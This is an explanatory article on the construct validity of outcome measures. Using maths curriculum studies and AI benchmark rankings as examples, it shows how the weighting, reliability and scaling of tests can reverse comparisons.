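# Construct validity of outcome measures: how the choice of test can reverse a comparison, in education research and in AI benchmarks

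## Constructs, tests and what makes a measure valid

In psychological and educational testing, construct validity is the extent to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s, and researchers now also apply it to tests that compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Construct validity matters when researchers use a test to compare two teaching programmes or two AI models, because another test labelled as measuring the same attribute may reverse the result.

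A pupil learning subtraction can pass either of two "mathematics tests" and fail the other. Suppose one test consists of problems such as 82 − 47, and the other consists of questions about why the method works, such as why one of the eight tens in 82 can be turned into ten ones, a step that teachers call regrouping or borrowing. If the pupil has drilled the column method, she may write 35 every time without knowing why the 8 became a 7. Or she may explain the exchange correctly with bundles of sticks, then forget to reduce the tens column and write 45.

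A few terms recur from here on. The construct is the attribute that the makers of a test want to measure but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An item is a single question or task. An outcome measure is the test or score that decides a comparison. Education researchers usually report such comparisons as an effect size:

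effect size = (average score of group A − average score of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If two classes average 54 and 50 on a test with an SD of 10, the effect size is the 4-point difference divided by 10, or 0.4. Dividing by the SD puts results from different tests on a common scale, but it doesn't make the tests measure the same construct. In AI, the usual outcome measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the usual result is the percentage of items that a model gets right.

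### Reliability and validity

A reliable test gives much the same result when it is repeated on another day, with another marker, or with a fresh set of similar items. A test is valid if its results depend on the skill or quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a school measured subtraction by counting how many printed subtraction problems each pupil could copy out in five minutes. The same children would come top on Monday and on Friday, so the scores would be highly reliable, but they would not be valid because they would measure handwriting instead of subtraction.

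Cronbach and Meehl cite an analysis of the Interpretation of Data Test, a test of reasoning, which found that scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true" whatever the item was about. A stable habit like this can make scores more consistent without making them a better measure of reasoning.

A measure needs some reliability, since a score that varies at random cannot track anything. But Cronbach and Meehl warned that high agreement among the items of a test may even lower its validity, if the construct is broad and the items are all alike. In *Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility in Two Samples*, Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star (2011) tested middle-school pupils on solving equations, and Cronbach's alpha was as low as .39 on some of their scales. Alpha is an index of agreement among items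 that approaches 1 when they all rise and fall together. They accepted the low figures because knowledge of a topic comes in pieces, and a pupil can have one piece without the next. That is a fair defence in a study of group patterns, but it would be a weak one if the scores were used to make a decision about a single child.

### Checking a test without an agreed criterion

Before 1955 testers had two main ways to defend a test. They could correlate its scores with a criterion, meaning the outcome they cared about. A block test, for example, may predict how well applicants will work, even if the employer has no interest in whether they can manipulate blocks. Or testers could define a universe of content, such as all two-digit subtractions, and sample items from it systematically. Both methods require that people already accept the criterion, or the universe of content, as an adequate definition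 of what they want to measure.

For many constructs no such agreement exists. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a drawing test whose score is supposed to indicate "compulsive rigidity". The natural criterion is a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than anything in the drawing. The rating then has to be checked against another criterion, which needs checking in turn, and so on without end.

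Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating "this test measures anxiety" as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. The investigator writes down what theory predicts about anxious people, derives what the scores should and should not be related to, and collects data. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws behind such predictions a nomological network. They illustrated the procedure with an imaginary test X that has a correlation of .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) The correlation itself needs no defence, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might equally measure academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' friends, .55 with how badly people work under electric shock and .68 with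 an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, although a measure of ambition should correlate with both. Together, these results make it hard to maintain that X measures ambition.

Such data sometimes allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in a test's scores is relevant to the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, then tentatively at least .60² = 36% is relevant. The true share would lie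 between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, and Cronbach and Meehl doubted that validity could usually be reduced to one number.

A test can also become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched their judgments. It then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Once the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer.

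A weakness of the method is that a failed prediction alone does not show whether the test is bad, the theory is wrong or the experiment was poor. The psychologist Anne Anastasi had argued in 1950 that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion is pure speculation. Cronbach and Meehl replied that an inference from a whole pattern of correlations is more than speculation, provided the steps are public and the data could contradict it. But they conceded that validation persuades only people who share the same definition of the construct. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean assaulting people and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces one of them that a test works will convince the other that it does not. Researchers can disagree in the same way about what "mathematics" includes.

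### Two threats to a score's meaning

In the 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick named two major threats to construct validity and wrote that both occur in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, an end-of-year mathematics test might consist entirely of column arithmetic. If a programme spent half its lessons on estimation and explanation, the test would not measure what students learned in those lessons. In AI, a benchmark labelled "mathematical reasoning" might contain only word problems with a single numerical answer. It would not test whether a model can write a proof, find the flaw in someone else's argument or recognise that a problem has no solution. Two models could get the same score but differ widely in all of these skills.

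Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can lower or raise scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly demanding text, on which poor readers seem to know less than they do. An example of irrelevant easiness is a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know. Both also occur in AI benchmarks. If a scoring program accepts only "0.5", a model that solves the problem and writes "one half" loses the mark. If the items and their answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

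Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, while American curriculum standards of the time treated it as part of the broader construct "mathematical power". Testers cannot judge whether an essay question improves or worsens the test until they have specified which of the two they want to measure.

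### Kinds of validity evidence

The main American guide to testing is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its treatment of validity has changed over the decades. Sireci and Padilla (2014), in *Validating assessments*, trace the change from four separate types of validity in the 1954 edition to five sources of evidence in the 1999 edition, all bearing on one overall judgement:

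- Content: do the items cover the construct, in sensible proportions?
- Response processes: do people reach their answers by the kind of thinking that the test is supposed to measure?
- Internal structure: do the items rise and fall together in the way the theory of the construct predicts?
- Relations to other measures: do the scores agree with what they should agree with, and differ from what they should differ from?
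- Consequences: what follows from using the scores, and does any harm come from a fault in the test?

Later sections rely heavily on evidence from other measures, which takes three forms. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct, such as a multiple-choice test and an essay test of reading comprehension. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of other constructs. For example, reading scores should correlate more strongly with other reading scores than with logic scores. Researchers need both kinds, since two tests may agree only because they share a format or scoring rule, which is called a method effect. One standard tool for separating method effects from agreement about the construct is a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Criterion evidence shows how well a score predicts or matches the real outcome it stands for, such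 as success in the next course.

Evidence about response processes, or how test-takers arrive at their answers, can change what a score means. If pupils fail a mathematics test and their written work shows that they misread the questions, a low mark no longer indicates weak mathematics. A high mark can also mislead, if pupils used a memorised routine on items meant to test reasoning.

### Procedural skill and conceptual understanding

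The two subtraction tests differ in whether they measure procedural skill or conceptual understanding, a distinction found in much of the research on mathematics teaching. Procedural skill is the ability to carry out a taught routine correctly, and conceptual understanding is knowing why a routine works and when it applies. *Not a One-Way Street* (Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star, 2015) explains how researchers measure each. Tests of procedure use familiar kinds of problem, sometimes slightly altered, and count correct answers or correct steps. Tests of understanding use relatively unfamiliar tasks, such as judging somebody else's method or explaining a principle, so that pupils cannot just follow a routine they already know.

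Understanding a concept and being able to carry out a related procedure go together. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) cite findings that children with a better grasp of place value more often succeed at borrowing. In their own experiment, they gave some elementary-school children a short lesson on a procedure for problems like 6 + 3 + 4 = 6 + __, others a short lesson on the idea that both sides of the equals sign must have the same value, and a control group neither. Compared with the control group, children taught the procedure understood the idea better, and those taught the idea were better at the procedure.

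Skill can also improve without understanding. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe a study by Canobi in which children practised arithmetic for ten minutes on nine occasions. When the problems came in an order that brought out the principles connecting them, both skill and understanding improved. The same problems in random order produced a modest gain in skill and none in understanding. Gilmore and Papadatou-Pastou (2009), in *Patterns of individual differences in conceptual understanding and arithmetical skill*, combined 14 studies of whether children grasp that subtraction undoes addition, and found reliable differences between children in how understanding and arithmetical skill combine.

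How clearly tests separate skill from understanding depends on when pupils take them. Schneider and colleagues gave 228 pupils the same test before and after three lessons on equations. They examined whether one factor, an unobserved dimension inferred from how scores move together, could account for both the skill items and the understanding items. Before the lessons it could not. A one-factor model scored .576 on an index of fit where anything above .95 counts as good, while a two-factor model scored 1.000. After the lessons the scores were closer, at .903 for one factor and .953 for two. Of two other indices that penalise complicated models, one was better for the two-factor model and the other was better for the one-factor model.

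When measures are weak, the choice between them can change a study's conclusion. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Schneider and Stern used four measures of conceptual knowledge and four of procedural knowledge to find out which kind develops first. Depending on which pair of measures they analysed, the results suggested that concepts come first, that procedures come first, that each helps the other develop, or that the two are independent. For each kind of knowledge, the four measures shared less than half of their variation. The rest came from random error or from abilities specific to one task, such as verbal fluency in a task that called for explanations.

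The same test item can measure different things in different children. For a ten-year-old who has practised regrouping for a year, 82 − 47 is a routine exercise. A younger child who has never seen the method has to work one out from what she knows about tens and ones, which takes understanding, but she gets the same mark for answering 35. This is why most measurement theorists attach validity to an interpretation of scores rather than to the test itself, although some hold that it is a property of the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's words, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A high score on the column problems may be good evidence that a class can subtract two-digit numbers but poor evidence that it understands place value, so the second conclusion needs separate support.

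## How a change of test can reverse a comparison

Suppose a school district tries two mathematics programmes, A and B. At the end of the year, pupils in programme A are 0.20 SD behind those in programme B on procedural skill but 0.30 SD ahead on conceptual understanding. If a single "mathematics test" includes both kinds of item, the weight given to each kind determines which programme scores higher.

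### Weighting the parts of a test

Let w be the weight of skill in the total score, which leaves 1 − w for understanding. Programme A's lead is then

A − B = −0.20w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 − 0.50w

On a test of mostly routine exercises, with w = 0.8, programme A's lead is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so programme B wins. On a test with w = 0.3, the lead is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15, so programme A wins. The programmes tie at w = 0.6. Two research teams could run equally careful experiments, one with each test, and reach opposite conclusions.

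The figures −0.10 and +0.15 are not quite effect sizes, because the total has an SD of its own. If each part has an SD of 1 and the two parts correlate at r among pupils in the same programme, then

SD of the total = √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r)

With r = 0.5, this SD is 0.92 for the first test and 0.89 for the second, which gives effect sizes of −0.11 and +0.17. Dividing by an SD changes the size of a difference but not its sign, because an SD is always positive.

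A component's effective weight can differ from its share of the marks because it depends on how widely scores vary. Suppose a test gives 50 marks to skill and 50 to understanding, but the skill marks have an SD of 15 and the understanding marks an SD of 5. Programme A's 0.20 SD deficit on skill is 0.20 × 15 = 3 marks, and its 0.30 SD advantage on understanding is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 marks, so it finishes 1.5 marks behind. The effective weight on skill, w, is 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.75, even though the marks are split equally.

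In general, if the differences on the two parts are d₁ and d₂ and the first part has weight w, the options tie at

w = d₂ ÷ (d₂ − d₁)

This crossing point lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs. A reversal also requires two tests whose weights are on opposite sides of the crossing point. Programme B scores higher on both a test with a skill weight of 0.65 and one with a skill weight of 0.95, even though the two tests look very different.

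Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, proved a matching result for any number of parts. The leader stays ahead under every weighting only if it scores at least as high on each part. They illustrated this with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to health, education and income. In the 2004 figures, Australia was ahead of Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland was ahead of Canada by the same margin. Australia scored higher on all three parts, so no weighting can put Sweden ahead. Ireland scored lower than Canada on health, and moving 5 percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two parts is enough to put Canada ahead.

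Foster and colleagues also measure how far the weights can move before the order changes. They divide the leader's overall lead by the sum of that lead and the rival's largest lead on any one part. For Ireland and Canada, the result is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.037) = 0.14, so the order holds until the weights have moved 14% of the way from equal weights to counting only health. For programmes A and B, also starting from equal weights, the result is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. Moving 20% of the way from w = 0.5 to w = 1 gives w = 0.6, the crossing point found above.

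### Random error

Lucky guesses and careless slips add to the spread of scores without moving the average difference between two groups. When researchers divide by the larger spread, they get a smaller effect size. Gilbert (2025), in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, gives the relation:

observed effect size = true effect size × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between pupils. If it is 0.64, a true lead of 0.30 SD appears on average as 0.24 SD, and a true deficit of 0.20 SD appears as 0.16 SD. The sign stays the same on average, although a single small study can show the opposite sign by chance.

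Gilbert checked this on 18,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 people and a ten-item test. Effect sizes based on ordinary total scores were too small whenever the true effect was above zero, and close to zero when the true effect was zero. Giving more weight to the more informative items made little difference. This is consistent with the algebra for programmes A and B. Weights can reverse a comparison only when the groups differ in opposite directions on different items, and all ten simulated items measured the same attribute.

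In ten datasets from real trials, changing the item weights reversed the sign of the estimate only once, on an 11-item test of parenting beliefs in China with a reliability of 0.43. Reliability that low may mean that the items did not all measure the same thing.

Measurement error can do more harm when researchers standardise two parts of a test separately and then add them. Suppose the skill items have a reliability of 0.81 and the understanding items only 0.36. The differences between programmes A and B shrink to −0.20 × 0.9 = −0.18 on skill and 0.30 × 0.6 = +0.18 on understanding, so the programmes tie at w = 0.5 instead of w = 0.6. At w = 0.55, programme A would lead on tests without error but trail on the real ones.

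### The choice of scale

A comparison can also reverse when the test items stay the same but the scoring scale changes. Test scores rank pupils, but the difference in knowledge between scores of 40 and 50 may not equal the difference between 80 and 90. Suppose three pupils in class A score 40, 50 and 90, and three in class B score 50, 60 and 60. Class A has the higher mean, 60 against 56.7. If the test's makers decide that differences above 60 reflect little extra knowledge and change the 90 to 65, the pupils' ranking stays the same, but class A's mean falls to 51.7, below class B's.

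This reversal is possible because neither class is ahead at every rank. Class B's lowest and middle scores are higher than class A's, but its top score is lower. If class A had scored 50, 60 and 90, it would have matched or beaten class B at every rank, and no order-preserving scale could have put class B ahead. Statisticians call this relationship stochastic dominance. It means that, for any score, the share of pupils at or below it is no larger in the leading group than in the other. The two groups' scores may still overlap heavily.

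More elaborate scoring does not settle the matter. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each pupil's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) explains that one can stretch the ability scale in any way that preserves order, adjust the model's curves to match, and fit the answers equally well. Most specialists accept this, though a minority hold that certain scales have equal steps.

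Bond and Lang examined how the choice of scale affects a well-known finding about American schools. Fryer and Levitt had reported that the gap in test scores between Black and white children is modest when they enter kindergarten and widens sharply in the early school years. Bond and Lang took reading scores from two large surveys. One used the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT), and the other, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), used its own assessment. They searched for the order-preserving scales that made the growth of the gap as small and as large as possible. The table gives white children's average lead in standard deviations (SDs).

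| Test | Scale | Kindergarten | Third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT | published | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| PIAT | smallest growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| PIAT | largest growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| ECLS-K | published | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | smallest growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K | largest growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

White children had the higher average throughout, whichever scale was used, but on the PIAT the choice of scale determined whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

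The same article illustrates this with a small example in which a test has four levels, a to d. Two Black pupils start at a and c, and two white pupils start at b and c. A year later, every pupil has moved up one level. If the step from b to c is tiny compared with the others, the gap between the two groups falls from about 1.15 SD to almost nothing. If the steps from a to b and from c to d are tiny instead, the gap grows from almost nothing to about 1.15 SD.

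The extreme scales have long flat stretches between a few large jumps, which may seem contrived. Bond and Lang reply that tests with a pass mark work in much the same way, and that children taking the PIAT must pass a word-recognition section before they reach the comprehension section. Still, they thought the range of possible results was too wide to be useful, so they looked for scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On the PIAT scale that best linked kindergarten reading to vocabulary at age three, the gap narrowed slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19 SD. On the ECLS-K scale that best linked the first and last tests, it grew from 0.47 to 0.73 SD, with all of the growth after first grade.

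In a follow-up, *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2018) scored each test result by the average amount of education that children with that result eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school. Scoring results this way gives the steps on the scale a meaning, but the answer then depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. Bond and Lang had pointed out that a scale based on wages differs from one based on the logarithm of wages.

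### How often two AI models change places

The same weighting algebra applies to AI benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 5 percentage points lower than model B on short-answer problems but 10 points higher on proof problems. If 80% of the benchmark's problems are short-answer and 20% are proofs, model A scores 2 points lower overall. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, model A scores 2.5 points higher.

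The choice of scale can change which model ranks higher when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 95% and 40% on two benchmarks and model B scores 88% and 48%. Model B has the higher average, 68% against 67.5%. But model A makes less than half as many errors on the first benchmark, and that difference counts for more on a scale that stretches differences near 100%. One such scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, on which model A averages 1.27 and model B averages 0.96.

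When two benchmarks rank many models, their correlation gives a rough idea of how often they will disagree about a pair. Suppose scores on both are roughly normal, meaning bell-shaped, and correlate at r across models. For two models picked at random,

probability that they change order = arccos(r) ÷ π

where arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. The formula follows from a picture. Standardise the difference between the two models on each benchmark. The second difference then equals r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random part. Plot the first difference along a horizontal axis and the independent part along a vertical one. With normal scores, a pair of models is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The first difference changes sign at the vertical axis, and the second changes sign at another line through the centre, at an angle of arccos(r)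 to it. The benchmarks disagree in the two opposite wedges between these lines, which cover 2 arccos(r) out of the full 2π.

Even two highly correlated tests put many pairs in a different order. The probability that they order a pair differently is 33% at r = 0.5, about 20% at r = 0.8, 14% at r = 0.9 and still about 10% at r = 0.95.

For scores that are not normally distributed, Foster and colleagues use Kendall's tau (τ) to calculate the exact share of pairs that change order. Tau is the number of pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, the share that changes order is (1 − τ) ÷ 2. Foster and colleagues applied this to an index of environmental performance in 149 countries, which combines environmental health with ecosystem vitality. Tau between the two parts was −0.053, so slightly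 more than half of all pairs of countries change order depending on which part is used.

Closely matched models swap order more often than the average pair, because a small lead on one benchmark predicts an even smaller lead on the other, and differences specific to the second benchmark can easily outweigh it. If scores are normally distributed and correlated at r = 0.8, the chance of a swap depends on the lead as follows, where SD is the standard deviation across models.

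| Lead on the first benchmark | Chance that the second reverses it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 46% |
| 0.5 SD | 32% |
| 1 SD | 17% |
| 2 SD | 3% |

A lead of 0.1 SD on the first benchmark predicts the order on the second little better than a coin toss. Country rankings show the same pattern. Among all 177 countries in the 2004 Human Development Index, 69.8% of pairs keep their order under every choice of weights, but among the top ten countries only 4 of 45 pairs do. Buyers who compare the two or three best models on the market are making a comparison like the one among the top ten countries.

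### When two studies disagree

A weighted sum of skill and understanding is a simplification, since a programme can affect every item differently. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) separates a programme's effect on the construct from effects tied to particular items. Only the effect on the construct should reappear on a test of the same construct with different items. Suppose one programme raises the success rate by 2 percentage points on 18 items and by 30 points on two items that resemble its own workbook. Its average gain is 4.8 points, which is more than that of a rival programme that gains 3 points on every item. Without the two workbook items, its average gain is 2 points, which is less than the rival's.

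Effects that vary from item to item are common. Halpin and Gilbert cite a re-analysis of 46 randomised trials in which 46 of 73 outcome measures showed statistically significant variation of this kind. When two studies reach opposite verdicts, a reader can therefore work through these questions:

1. Do the tests measure different constructs? Sort the items of each test into skill and understanding and estimate the weights. If one programme leads on both, different weights cannot explain the disagreement.

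2. Does one test match the teaching more closely? Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, give the example of a programme on fractions, which may raise scores only on the fraction items in a test of all fifth-grade mathematics. Lessons in eliminating wrong options could likewise help with multiple-choice items and leave open questions unaffected. If the answers to individual items are available, Halpin and Gilbert's method compares the plain average effect with an estimate that resists the influence of unusual items. A large difference between the two suggests that the result depends on the particular items.

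3. Did pupils take the tests at different times or with different help? Items on earlier material can become harder as a class moves on, as Gilbert and colleagues note, and one programme may have moved on sooner. Check also whether pupils had calculators, notes or other aids.

4. Do the studies use different scales? Compare the groups rank by rank, or at several cut-off scores. If one group is ahead at the bottom and the other at the top, the order of the means depends on the scale.

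5. Could chance or a difference in samples explain it? Suppose programme A's true lead is 0.10 SD and two studies each test 100 pupils per programme. Even with the same test, they will point in opposite directions about 36% of the time. Separate studies also differ in their pupils and teachers, so the clearest evidence that the test caused a reversal comes from giving both tests to the same pupils.

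## Mathematics curricula judged on skills and on understanding

Since the 1960s, researchers have run several large comparisons of mathematics curricula in which the same pupils took tests of both skill and understanding. A few found a reversal, with one curriculum ahead on skill and the other on understanding. More often, one curriculum did better on one of the tests and there was no clear difference on the other. In most comparisons, schools had chosen their own curricula, so the groups may have differed before the teaching began.

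An early case is the National Longitudinal Study of Mathematical Abilities, which began in 1962 and included more than 100,000 American pupils. The School Mathematics Study Group, which ran it, had also written some of the best-known "new math" textbooks, which emphasized the structure of mathematics. Its researchers scored computation separately from comprehension, application and analysis. Pupils who used the Group's textbooks tended to do worse on computation but better on the other three than pupils who used conventional textbooks. A single total score would have hidden this pattern. However, the schools had chosen their own textbooks, and the researchers had an interest in the result.

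### Project Follow Through

Follow Through was a US government programme for poor children in the first years of elementary school. Outside sponsors each designed a teaching model, and communities recommended by state officials took part. The evaluation covered 13 models and more than 20,000 pupils, who spent four years in the programme. Nobody assigned children or schools to models at random. The research firm Abt Associates concluded from the data in 1977 that "models that emphasize basic skills succeed better". The best known of these was Direct Instruction, in which teachers follow scripted lessons.

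Abt Associates sorted the models into three groups: basic skills, cognitive/conceptual and affective/cognitive. It classified the outcome measures similarly. *No Simple Answer* (House, Glass and colleagues, 1978) objected to both classifications. It pointed out that nearly all the models taught reading, writing and arithmetic, and that the "cognitive" models put as much weight as the "basic" ones on reading with comprehension and on using arithmetic in everyday problems. The models labelled "basic" concentrated on mechanics. The outcome classification also put two very similar parts of the Metropolitan Achievement Test, the main test in the evaluation, in different categories.

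House and colleagues thought the Metropolitan a good choice among standardised tests, but they objected to what the evaluators left out. The tests favoured models that taught spelling, punctuation and capitalisation over models that taught reading comprehension and mathematical problem solving. The evaluators did not test whether children could read aloud, write a story or turn an ordinary problem into numbers. For more advanced academic outcomes, they relied on Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, in which children choose the piece that completes a pattern. House and colleagues considered it closer to an intelligence test than to a test of anything schools teach. They were describing construct underrepresentation, and if they were right, the evaluation could not have detected a reversal.

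The developers of Direct Instruction had already argued that their model's advantage was not limited to mechanics. In *The Ultimate Rejection of Follow Through Data*, Engelmann (2006) published a letter that he and Wesley Becker had sent to the US Office of Education in 1977. They cited the Office's own synthesis of the evaluation, which identified Direct Instruction as generally effective on basic skills, cognitive skills and affective measures such as self-esteem. They also wrote that its pupils outscored those of other sponsors by a quarter to a full SD in reading, language, mathematics and spelling on the Metropolitan.

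Engelmann and Becker had designed the model, so they were hardly neutral, but a lead on all three kinds of outcome means that the choice among them did not reverse the comparison. The lead is weaker evidence about understanding than it looks, because if the evaluators sorted similar subtests into different categories, the lead on the "cognitive" measures may partly repeat the lead on the "basic" ones. House and colleagues also doubted the affective measures, which agreed poorly with one another and required young children to make sophisticated judgments about their own feelings.

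Part of the dispute concerned statistics. House and colleagues reanalysed some of the data by a method they considered equally defensible, and the models no longer differed reliably. They also argued that statistical adjustment could not remove the differences between groups of children who had started school at different levels. In the early 1980s, Carl Bereiter and Midian Kurland reanalysed the data by comparing the models directly with one another, whereas the original analysis had compared each model with its own control groups. Direct Instruction and another behavioural model, Behavior Analysis, came out ahead on the achievement tests. This result supports the original ranking, but it uses the same test scores, so it cannot address the complaint about outcomes the tests did not measure.

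The two sides also interpreted the differences between towns in opposite ways. House and colleagues stressed that a model could work well in one town and badly in another. The Office of Education agreed, telling Engelmann and Becker that no approach had been consistently effective in every project. Engelmann and Becker blamed the inconsistency in their own results largely on one site, Grand Rapids. It scored about half an SD below the other Direct Instruction sites that began in kindergarten, and they said it had not carried out the model. Even if they were right about Grand Rapids, the scores don't show whether Direct Instruction pupils could write a better story. Some sponsors ran their own evaluations and reported gains in children's spoken or written language, but those gains don't show that Direct Instruction pupils would have done worse on the sponsors' tests.

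### Core-Plus and algebra without a calculator

In the 1990s, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for 13 new mathematics curricula. These "reform" curricula gave more time to reasoning about realistic problems and less to practising procedures. In 2000, Huntley and colleagues compared one of them, the high school curriculum Core-Plus, with traditional courses. Their study is among 95 comparisons covered in *Comparative Studies* (National Academies Press), part of a 2004 review by a National Research Council committee.

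Huntley and colleagues wrote three tests. The first had algebra problems in realistic contexts and allowed calculators. In the second, pupils manipulated symbols with no context and no calculator, and in the third they solved problems in groups. For example, a problem on the first test might be to find how many minutes of calls make two phone plans cost the same, if one is $12 plus 20 cents a minute and the other is $20 plus 10 cents a minute. On the second test, pupils might have to solve 12 + 0.2x = 20 + 0.1x. The equation is the same, but pupils taking the first test have to write it down before solving it, and may solve it with a graph on the calculator.

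Core-Plus pupils did better on the contextual problems and worse on the symbolic ones. This reversal is real, and plausible given what pupils practised in each course. The cause is less clear, because the two tests differed in both context and access to calculators. Pupils used to graphing calculators might fail a bare equation mainly because they have no calculator. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give pupils contextual problems without calculators and bare equations with them.

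Huntley and colleagues also looked at whether pupils who could plan or interpret a solution could carry it out. The correlation between the two skills was 0.26 in the traditional courses and 0.35 in Core-Plus, so one skill accounts for only about 7% and 12% of the variation in the other. Random error in the scores would lower both correlations, but they still suggest that a test of one skill is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

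In a separate study, Hirsch and Schoen followed 1,457 Core-Plus pupils for three years and reported that the pupils' scores on a national test of quantitative thinking rose relative to national norms. They say the test requires very little symbolic algebra, so a school that saw only those scores would not see the weakness that Huntley and colleagues measured.

None of the 95 comparisons was a full randomised experiment. In the one study that assigned pupils to curricula at random, a single teacher taught both classes. The National Research Council's committee also warned that pupils in the same class do not learn independently of one another, so comparing a few classes provides less evidence than comparing the same number of pupils who learned independently.

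### Connected Mathematics in the LieCal study

Researchers have tested the Connected Mathematics Project (CMP), a reform curriculum for grades 6 to 8, more often than most other curricula. The most detailed study is the LieCal project, reported in *Longitudinal investigation of the curricular effect* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2011). In one urban district, the researchers randomly selected seven schools that had already adopted CMP, then picked seven similar schools with more traditional curricula. They did not randomly assign schools to curricula. The study began with 1,284 sixth-graders, 695 of them in CMP classes, and followed them for three years.

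The curricula taught equations very differently. Only about 8% of the linear equation problems in CMP involved solving an equation with no context, compared with nearly 70% in the traditional curriculum that Cai and colleagues analysed. In 620 observed lessons, CMP teachers emphasised concepts more, while the other teachers emphasised procedures more.

Pupils took two tests at the start of grade 6 and at the end of each grade. The multiple-choice test included computation items such as 14.04 ÷ 13, equations such as x − 5 = 5, and "translation" items, in which pupils matched a sentence about prices to a number sentence. The other test had five or six open-ended tasks. In one, one guest arrives at a party on the first ring of the doorbell, three on the second, five on the third, and so on. Pupils had to work out how many arrive on the 10th ring and the 100th, find the ring on which 299 guests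 arrive, and state a rule. A pupil can find the answer for the 10th ring, 19, by counting up in twos, but for the 100th she almost has to see that the number of guests is twice the ring number, minus one.

The table shows the average gain from grade 6 to grade 8, on a scale from 200 to 800, and the difference in annual growth between the curricula, estimated by a statistical model that uses every round of testing. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the curricula had the same effect on growth.

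| Type of item | Gain, CMP | Gain, other curricula | CMP's extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | 90 | 70 | +4.6 (p = .006) |
| Translation | 108 | 89 | +4.8 (p = .03) |
| Computation | 50 | 63 | −3.9 (p = .05) |
| Equation solving | 67 | 76 | −0.8 (p = .70) |

Cai and colleagues concluded that CMP pupils gained more in understanding without sacrificing basic skills. That seems fair for growth in equation solving, although CMP pupils began 46 points behind the others and were still 36 points behind at the end. It is more doubtful for computation. The average gains did not differ significantly, but 78% of pupils in traditional classes improved, against 60% in CMP classes. After adjustment for ethnicity, CMP pupils gained 5.7 points a year more on open-ended tasks and 4.3 points a year less on computation, and both differences were statistically significant. Over three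 years, that is an advantage of about 0.20 SD on open-ended tasks and a disadvantage of about 0.14 SD on computation. By that analysis, the choice of test reverses the LieCal comparison, and CMP would do worse on any test of the two skills that gave computation more than about 58% of the weight.

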